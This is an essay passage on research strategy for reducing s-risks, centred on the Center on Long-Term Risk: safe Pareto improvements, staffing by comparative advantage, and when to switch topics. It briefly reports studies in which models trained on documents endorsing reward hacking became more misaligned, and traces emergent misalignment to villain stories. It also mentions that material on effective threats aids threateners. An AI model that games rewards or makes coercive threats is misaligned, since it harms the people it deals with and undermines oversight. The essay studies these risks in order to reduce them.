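Under the revised plan, DiGiovanni wants to write a "pitch" for the technical staff who decide how companies train and deploy models. It would explain safe Pareto improvements with historical precedents, such as settling a battle by single combat, and show examples of current models reasoning badly about them. It would then suggest easy ways to keep the option open, without asking for burdensome or far-reaching changes to training. CLR may also produce a checklist of warning signs that a company is about to rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident.

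*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for finding failures that nearly everyone would recognise as mistakes. The planned tests start with ordinary chats and progress to simulated negotiations between AI agents. They are meant to provide evidence for the pitch to safety teams, who would probably find a clear mistake by their own model more persuasive than a theory about future wars. But such failures may turn up in only a small fraction of prompts, and later models may behave differently from current ones.

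The leverage formula fits this work badly because a company that adds one clause to its rules doesn't redirect anyone. It makes more sense to count the conflicts the clause would affect. Suppose five companies each run one powerful AI, and two of them have rules that accidentally block safe Pareto improvements. If an improvement needs both sides to take part, it is possible in only three of the ten pairs of AIs. Persuading one company to change its rule raises this to six pairs, and persuading the other raises it to all ten. The second change adds more pairs than the first, so it would be a mistake to stop after one success.

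Among other low-effort changes, CLR is considering adding good material on safe Pareto improvements to training data. A recent experiment gives reason for caution. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model seemed to accept this when asked, and even defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Documents worked better when they taught a new association than when they contradicted an old one.

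Safe Pareto improvements are obscure enough that training a model on documents about them might mostly create new associations. The documents could cause problems where they contradict something the model has already learned, such as a rule against ever changing its goals. A company should therefore test how the documents affect a small model's behaviour after further training, as well as its statements about the material.

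### The danger of publicising threats

Influencing the larger field requires publicity, but publicizing some facts about threats could help the people or AIs who make them. For example, an article that explains which commitments make extortion effective is also useful to extortionists. CLR already communicates cautiously about s-risks, which limits how many people it can reach.

Public writing may also affect AI models directly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced features that cause emergent misalignment back to a sample of one million web documents, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening individual features in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. These results are a reason to avoid vivid scenarios when a table of payoffs would make the same point.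 They don't show that a few more stories about sadistic AIs would make models crueller, since the web already contains so many stories about villains.

The risk depends on the output. A general explanation of why AIs might fail to bargain is unlikely to teach a capable AI anything, but a large collection of successful threats, written to test models, could be good training material for a threatener. Specialists should share such data privately with safety teams. DiGiovanni takes a similar precaution with a benchmark of research ability. CLR plans to keep it internal for now because companies could use it to improve conceptual reasoning in general.

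Secrecy has drawbacks too. Private work cannot attract newcomers, and outside researchers cannot find its errors. In the formula, private work lacks the low β that makes published methods attractive in a growing field. A reasonable compromise is to publish the methods and overall results but keep the most effective threats private.

### Resistance to ideas tied to one moral view

Many people in the larger fields associate s-risks with the view that preventing suffering matters more than anything else. If they reject that view, they may dismiss a proposal to reduce s-risks without considering whether it would work. Ajantaival (2025) replies in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* that people can value the prevention of s-risks without being particularly suffering-focused. Someone who cares about rights or virtue also has reason to prevent a disaster with vast numbers of victims.

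In the argument's analogy, preventing extinction is like buying more tickets in a lottery whose possible outcomes include s-risks. People disagree about whether to buy more, but almost everyone would like the existing tickets to be better. Ajantaival accepts that preventing extinction and reducing s-risks involve trade-offs, but thinks that targeted work on s-risks, which does not try to bring about extinction, can appeal to both sides.

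Ajantaival therefore recommends working through "positive proxies", conditions that make s-risks less likely and that other people also want. Examples include cooperative norms around new technologies, wider moral concern, and safeguards against sadistic or vengeful people in power. Progress on these is easier to measure than a reduction in s-risk. Working on them may also be better for morale, because a researcher who prevents a remote disaster may never see any result from the work.

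This is a good answer to the objection that s-risk work serves only one moral view. It is less convincing as a guide to where a specialist should work, because people are most likely to pursue widely appealing goals anyway. Suppose a broader message raises the share of the larger field that a specialist redirects, from 0.2% to 0.8%, but cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1. The one-year gain then falls from 0.6 to 0.48 specialist-years. Work on a broad proxy may also stop serving its original purpose, a danger Ajantaival acknowledges. For example, a programme to promote cooperation could succeed by every measure without ever dealing with threats.

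The best proxies are ones that many people would support but few are working on. Testing models for spite and punitiveness is a good candidate, since no company wants to sell a vindictive assistant. Another is making sure that rules don't accidentally prohibit safe Pareto improvements, because nobody benefits from a more destructive war. Specialists can argue for either on ordinary safety grounds, but they should still be open about their interest in s-risks, because a safety team that discovered an undisclosed motive might not trust their next proposal.

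## Dividing a small group's time and choosing when to move

A group of ten people can't test models for spite, develop safe Pareto improvements, draft protections for sentient software and advise funders at once. Even after dropping the work that outsiders do well, it has to decide who should work on each task and which tasks can wait.

### Comparative advantage

Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other valuable work by doing it than anyone else would. They don't have to be the best at it. The illustrative table shows what two researchers could each produce in a year if they did only one kind of work.

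| | Units of s-risk theory | Units of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 4 | 2 |
| Alignment researcher | 6 | 12 |

The alignment researcher is faster at both theory and experiments. But in the time it takes to produce one unit of theory, the alignment researcher could produce two units of experiments, while the specialist could produce only half a unit. If the specialist does the theory and the alignment researcher does the experiments, they produce 4 units of theory and 12 of experiments in a year. If the alignment researcher does the theory instead, producing 4 units takes eight months, and the remaining four months yield only 4 units of experiments. The specialist can add 2, so the pair produce the same amount of theory but half as many experiments.

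This division of labour fails if the alignment researcher's experiments don't serve the specialist's aim. Someone who spends the year studying why models cheat on coding tasks has done nothing to test a theory about threats. Suppose the good done is √(T × E), where T is the amount of theory and E is the amount of experimental work that bears on it, so neither is useful alone. If the alignment researcher does no relevant experiments, the specialist does best to split the year equally between theory and experiments, which gives √(2 × 1), or 1.4 units. If the alignment researcher spends two months on relevant experiments, E is 2 without the specialist's help. The specialist should then do only theory, which doubles the result to √(4 × 2), or 2.8 units.

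So the specialist needs only a small part of the alignment researcher's time, as long as it goes to the right questions. Mentoring is one way to get that time. In the first half of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) led three projects with 15 mentees in SPAR, a research mentorship programme. The projects were about how training generalises, a benchmark for selective learning and improvements to inoculation prompting, but none was specifically about spite or threats.

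### Who is best placed to find safeguards

In 2023, Gloor argued that alignment researchers were better placed than s-risk specialists to find concrete safeguards against AI-related s-risks. Most researchers start from a problem and look for ways to fix it, but Gloor and other early s-risk researchers started from outcomes that would be overwhelmingly bad by their values and then asked whether they could happen. People therefore entered the field because of their motivation, and few had the skills to work on how developers design and train advanced AI, which the most promising safeguards depend on.

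Gloor also worried that people who look for reasons a disaster might happen will overestimate its likelihood. Alignment researchers could offer a fresh view, especially if they thought about the subject before reading specialists' work. Gloor was mainly appealing to those who already think about how the future might unfold, and hoped they would at least watch for when a safeguard became feasible. The argument doesn't extend to efforts such as widening moral concern, which need less technical knowledge.

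Skill alone doesn't establish a comparative advantage, though. The alignment researcher in the table is better at theory than the specialist but should still leave it to the specialist. Gloor lists opportunity costs as something alignment researchers should consider, but doesn't estimate them. They have probably fallen since 2023, because hundreds more people can now do the mainstream work that a researcher who switched would leave behind. Crowding-in therefore strengthens Gloor's appeal, at least for alignment researchers whose current projects others could easily take over.

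CLR's later history supports part of the argument, since CLR in effect accepted that it lacked the skills Gloor had described. In a review of 2023, Clifton, then CLR's executive director, prioritized hiring researchers for experiments on language models. Clifton wasn't sure how much CLR could learn from current models about the systems it ultimately wanted to influence, but thought the practice would help when more advanced models arrived.

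It acquired them fairly quickly. A later version of the emergent misalignment paper, with Jan Betley of the research group Truthful AI as first author, appeared in *Nature*, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's publications list. Specialists can evidently learn to run good experiments, particularly with experienced collaborators, but whether they should depends on what they would give up to do so.

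In the summer of 2026, CLR had eight research fellows. Six worked on AI personas, one on safe Pareto improvements with an outside mentor, and one on broader s-risk strategy. Yet CLR was short of people for its own research on safe Pareto improvements, which hardly anyone else does. Applicants' skills may explain the imbalance, since far more people can train language models than can do unusual game theory. Still, the comparative-advantage argument implies that the next suitable hire should work on bargaining.

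Theory is useful to alignment researchers only if they can read it. Clifton wrote that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had built up "a lot of research debt" in 2023, when most of its work on commitments and safe Pareto improvements was non-public. CLR planned to spend at least the first half of 2024 turning internal progress into something it could share. Two years later, it was still writing up earlier internal work for collaborators. A group that specializes in theory loses much of the benefit of dividing the work if it leaves its results in private documents.

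### What CLR's departures add

Three people left CLR in 2023, and larger changes followed in 2025. According to *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Clifton stepped down in January 2025 because of growing doubts about whether anyone can tell if interventions against s-risks will reduce or increase total suffering, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. CLR's three other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton moved part-time to the grantmaker Polaris Ventures, mainly to lead its animal welfare grants. Mia Taylor, who took over as research director, left in August.

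More AI safety researchers would not have resolved Clifton's cluelessness about whether s-risk research helps at all, because crowding-in affects only how much an extra person can add. Clifton still cared about preventing suffering but no longer thought this research was a reliable way to do it. The motivation that Gloor saw as a strength of specialists can therefore lead people to leave the field as well as join it.

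Most of the doubts came from people who did theory. If CLR had left all experiments to outsiders, it might have had a much harder 2025. But experimental teams can also lose staff. Daniel Tan, whom CLR hired from its 2025 fellowship, has been on sabbatical with Arcadia Impact's alignment team since May 2026, and the move may become permanent.

The comparative-advantage calculation leaves out this fragility. A specialist group should do most of the theory itself, but also employ at least one person who can run experiments and judge other people's. That person should concentrate on tests that outsiders are unlikely to do, such as whether a model will accept a loss to hurt a rival.

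### Dividing ten people between three tasks

Suppose a group has ten staff and three equally important tasks, each with logarithmic returns. An extra person on a task then does 1 ÷ R units of good a year, where R is the total relevant effort on that task. If R is lower on one task than on another, the group can do more good by moving someone from the second task to the first. The best division therefore gives every staffed task the same R.

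Suppose relevant outside effort is equivalent to 2 specialists on bargaining between AIs, 5 on malicious traits and 3 on protections for sentient software. Adding the group's ten staff brings the total to 20, or about 6.7 per task if divided equally. The table shows how many of the ten staff each task would get, and how that changes if outside effort on malicious traits grows to 50. All the numbers are illustrative.

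| Task | Outside effort at first | Staff at first | Outside effort later | Staff later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining between AIs | 2 | 4.7 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Malicious traits | 5 | 1.7 | 50 | 0 |
| Protections for sentient software | 3 | 3.7 | 3 | 4.5 |

After the growth, an extra person working on malicious traits does 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02, units of good. The group does the most good by putting all ten staff on the other two tasks. This brings each task to 7.5 people, at which point an extra person does about 0.13 units of good. Work on malicious traits would have to be about seven times as important as either of the other tasks to justify one full-time specialist.

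Under the formula, the last specialist leaves malicious traits when outside effort reaches 7.5, which is only 1.5 times the original 5 and well below 50. A group that waits until a topic is obviously crowded may have stayed too long. Applying fractional results such as 1.7 also requires some judgement, because even a very small team takes effort to set up.

The answer can change if outside work is a complement. Suppose the group keeps one person on malicious traits and divides the other nine so that bargaining and software protections each have a total of 7. Compared with having no one on malicious traits, the loss on those two tasks is

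2 × ln(7.5 ÷ 7) = 0.138.

If the specialist who stays only adds to the work of the 50 outsiders, the gain is ln(51 ÷ 50), or 0.020, and staying is a mistake. But the specialist might also persuade outsiders to include questions about spite and punishment in their tests. Making the outsiders' work 13% more useful for reducing s-risks would be equivalent to adding more than six outsiders and would offset the loss, so keeping one person there is justified if the improvement is larger than that.

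Keeping three people to work with the larger AI safety field is much less likely to be justified than keeping one. One person can read the field's papers, answer its researchers' questions and suggest better tests, and a second would repeat much of that. The group should therefore choose someone who likes working with outsiders, and check after a year whether any outsiders did something differently because of that person's work.

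### Effort that will arrive later

The calculation includes only people who are working now. If a task's benefits depend on the total work done before some deadline, people who join later also lower the value of present work. Suppose two tasks look equally neglected today because each has had 10 researcher-years of work, but the first will receive another 40 before anyone needs the answer and the second only 5. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year does 1/50 of a unit of good on the first task and 1/15 on the second, which is more than three times as much.

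Much of the later effort may come from AI systems. *Which questions can't we punt*, an EA Forum post, argues that strategy researchers should concentrate on decisions people must make before that help arrives. It defines this early period as ending a month or two after the world can do 100 times as much strategic research as it does today. Its rough guess is that this will take about five years, perhaps as few as 1.5 or as many as 15.

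The post recommends mostly postponing several topics close to s-risks, including space governance, many questions about AI welfare, and acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other's choices. This advice directly affects CLR, which works on preventing mistakes in acausal trade. The post makes exceptions for basic concepts, for finding out when an issue will arise, and for choices that would be hard to reverse.

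One commenter on the post calculated how much difference this should make. If there is a 50% chance that later researchers will do vastly more work on a topic, the expected value of working on it now roughly halves. If returns are logarithmic, the topic should then get half as much total work as an equally important topic that won't get this later work. At a 90% chance, it should get a tenth as much.

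In the original ten-person example, a 50% chance that later AI-assisted research will make current work on bargaining redundant would reduce the bargaining staff from 4.7 to 2, with 3 people working on malicious traits and 5 on software protections. Bargaining would lose its last specialist once the chance exceeded about 78%. A group that postpones a question should therefore keep some staff on it unless the group is quite sure that later research will make their work redundant.

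For most issues, the commenter found it hard to be more than 90% sure that AI help would arrive in time. AI systems might become good at engineering long before they are good at philosophy. Outside researchers might not have access to the best systems, or an answer might have to circulate for years before decision-makers accept it. A respondent argued that 90% was easier to reach than the commenter thought, and suggested that people working on such a topic should plan specifically for futures in which the help comes too late. For bargaining, that means writing advice that a company's staff could use without a capable AI adviser.

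### What to do early and what to leave

Later entrants also make some early work more valuable, because they can build on it. Suppose a specialist spends a year producing a clear definition of spite and a reliable test for it, and this makes 40 later researcher-years 5% more productive. That one year of work then adds the equivalent of 2 researcher-years, whereas another ordinary experiment would add only its own result. Early entrants should therefore favour definitions, tests and shared code, and publish them before other researchers settle on worse ones.

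Work also has to start early if a near-term choice could rule out a solution. This danger motivates the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on safe Pareto improvements. But researchers can wait to decide which improvement two future AIs should choose, because nobody has to make that choice soon.

Other safeguards depend on the design of systems that don't exist yet. Gloor compared work on them to alignment research before it was clear that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, could lead fairly directly to human-level AI. Much of what researchers could do then was hard to connect to a real system. A safeguard for an advanced AI's goals may have the same problem if researchers design it for the wrong kind of training.

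Whether a group should wait depends on how much time it will have afterwards. Suppose a safeguard takes three researcher-years, and a company will finalise its training methods one year after the design becomes known. A group with three suitable people available on that day can wait, but a group with only one would have to do some of the preparation now. It could begin with parts that would be useful for several designs, such as a way to measure whether an AI cares about the suffering of others.

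*Case for emergency response teams* proposes keeping such people available through a reserve whose members do other jobs and train together once a year. Paying them to wait for an emergency would probably waste too much of their time. Its example is EpiFor, a forecasting project during the COVID-19 pandemic, which worked only because its core members already knew each other and would have been more effective if they had practised together first. A similar s-risk reserve could include former CLR staff who now work on mainstream safety. They would know both the theory and the latest systems, provided they stayed interested.

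### Strategic readiness

CLR has used the name "strategic readiness" for its research on when and how to intervene against s-risks. The aim is to identify the conditions under which it would be safe to act on CLR's persona and bargaining work. Part of the work is deciding which developments would show that it is time to act.

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of robustness, crediting Anni Leskelä with the framework. An intervention is robust if the case for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as unforeseen ways it could backfire. Outcome robustness means that changing some broad feature of the world in a given direction would do more good than harm. Implementation robustness means that a particular measure would produce that change without serious side effects.

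The outcome robustness of making AI systems less spiteful depends on whether less spite would make the future better even if some rivals offered worse deals to AIs that seemed less spiteful. The implementation robustness depends on whether a given training method reduces spite or only teaches a model to hide it. If a group is 80% confident that less spite would be better and 80% confident that the method reduces it, and treats the two as independent, it should be only 64% confident in both. More experiments could raise its confidence in the method but would do little to settle whether less spite is good.

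The distinction also helps a group decide when to act. A group that is confident about the goal but not the method should run small tests and wait before asking companies to change anything. A group that is confident about the method but not the goal needs more theory or a different goal, because better technology won't help. Specialists have a clear comparative advantage in this work, because most outsiders have no reason to ask whether a safety measure might increase astronomical suffering.

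The work seems to have shrunk, which is therefore a concern. CLR's summer 2026 update lists only two research streams, personas and safe Pareto improvements. The fellow working on s-risk strategy and CLR's research on what safe Pareto improvements require may each cover some of it. But CLR is about to send proposals to AI companies, so at least one of its ten people should spend most of their time working out whether and when to send them.

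Strategic readiness research doesn't answer Clifton's doubts, because if the long-term effects of every intervention are impossible to judge, nobody will ever know when to act. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper that Clifton wrote with Sylvester Kollin, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, explores one response, which is to set aside the consequences nobody can assess and base decisions on the rest. They argue that this favours helping those alive now over trying to influence the far future. CLR's new leaders took the problem seriously but thought CLR should continue its mission. DiGiovanni, one of the researchers who shared Clifton's view, still leads the work on safe Pareto improvements.

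### The cost of changing topics

The further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. Nature Asia reports this finding from a study by Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues, who analysed 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents from 1985 to 2015. After large moves, researchers had more trouble getting published and received fewer citations than after small ones. The same pattern appeared when an outside shock, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew people into a new subject.

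This penalty may apply even at the start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were at a disadvantage in admissions if they were changing discipline. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of this admissions disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive.

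Citations and graduation rates are poor measures of suffering prevented, and some of the penalty may reflect prejudice against outsiders. A specialist who leaves a crowded topic could be cited less and still do more good. But the findings are still a reason to keep moves short and to find a collaborator in the new field before moving. CLR made a short move when it decided to narrow its work from personality traits in general to malevolent ones, whereas drafting international law on sentient software would be a very long move for the same researchers.

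The ten-person example shows when changing topic is worthwhile. Suppose someone who moves produces nothing for a year. If outside effort on malicious traits has grown to 50 and the group hasn't yet reacted, a specialist there does about 0.02 units of good a year, compared with 0.15 on either of the other tasks. Someone who moves makes up for the lost year within two months of starting to produce again. If outside effort has grown only to 7.5, the specialist does 0.11 units a year by staying, still compared with 0.15 elsewhere, and making up for the lost year takes two years and eight months after they start producing again. Under the formula, everyone should already leave at that point, but in practice it would be better to leave existing staff where they are and put new hires on the other tasks.

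Another disadvantage of leaving a topic entirely is that the group may need to return to it. If there is a 20% chance each year that it will have to, and rebuilding its knowledge would take three researcher-years, the expected time lost is 0.6 researcher-years annually. Keeping someone on the topic half-time takes slightly less, at 0.5. If the group does leave, it should first spend a month or two writing up what it knows, including what failed. CLR's unpublished backlog, for example, would be very hard to use if the few people who understand it left.

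### When to reopen the decision

Because changing research areas takes a lot of time and effort, a group shouldn't reallocate its time whenever a funder announces a new programme. An annual review is probably enough, unless one of the following happens sooner.

- Outside teams hire people for a task on which the group has staff, and those people start producing work that the group had planned to do. An announcement or a grant alone is weaker evidence.
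- An outside team publishes essentially the same result as the group within a few months, and then it happens again.
- Outsiders ask for help with threats, spite or commitments more often than the group can provide it. This suggests that their work is a complement, and that the group should add people instead of leaving.
- A company begins to write rules that could rule out safe Pareto improvements, which brings forward the deadline for work on them.
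- Developers change how they build advanced AI, so that experiments on today's language models no longer tell researchers much about it.
- AI assistants begin to reason well about bargaining. CLR is building a benchmark that could detect this. Specialists could then postpone more of the theory and spend more time checking what the assistants produce.
- The group finds a plausible way for one of its own interventions to increase s-risks. It should then pause any attempt to get that intervention adopted, though not necessarily the research.
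- Someone leaves who was the only person able to do a task.
- A large outside programme closes or changes direction, which could make a topic that the group had dropped neglected again.
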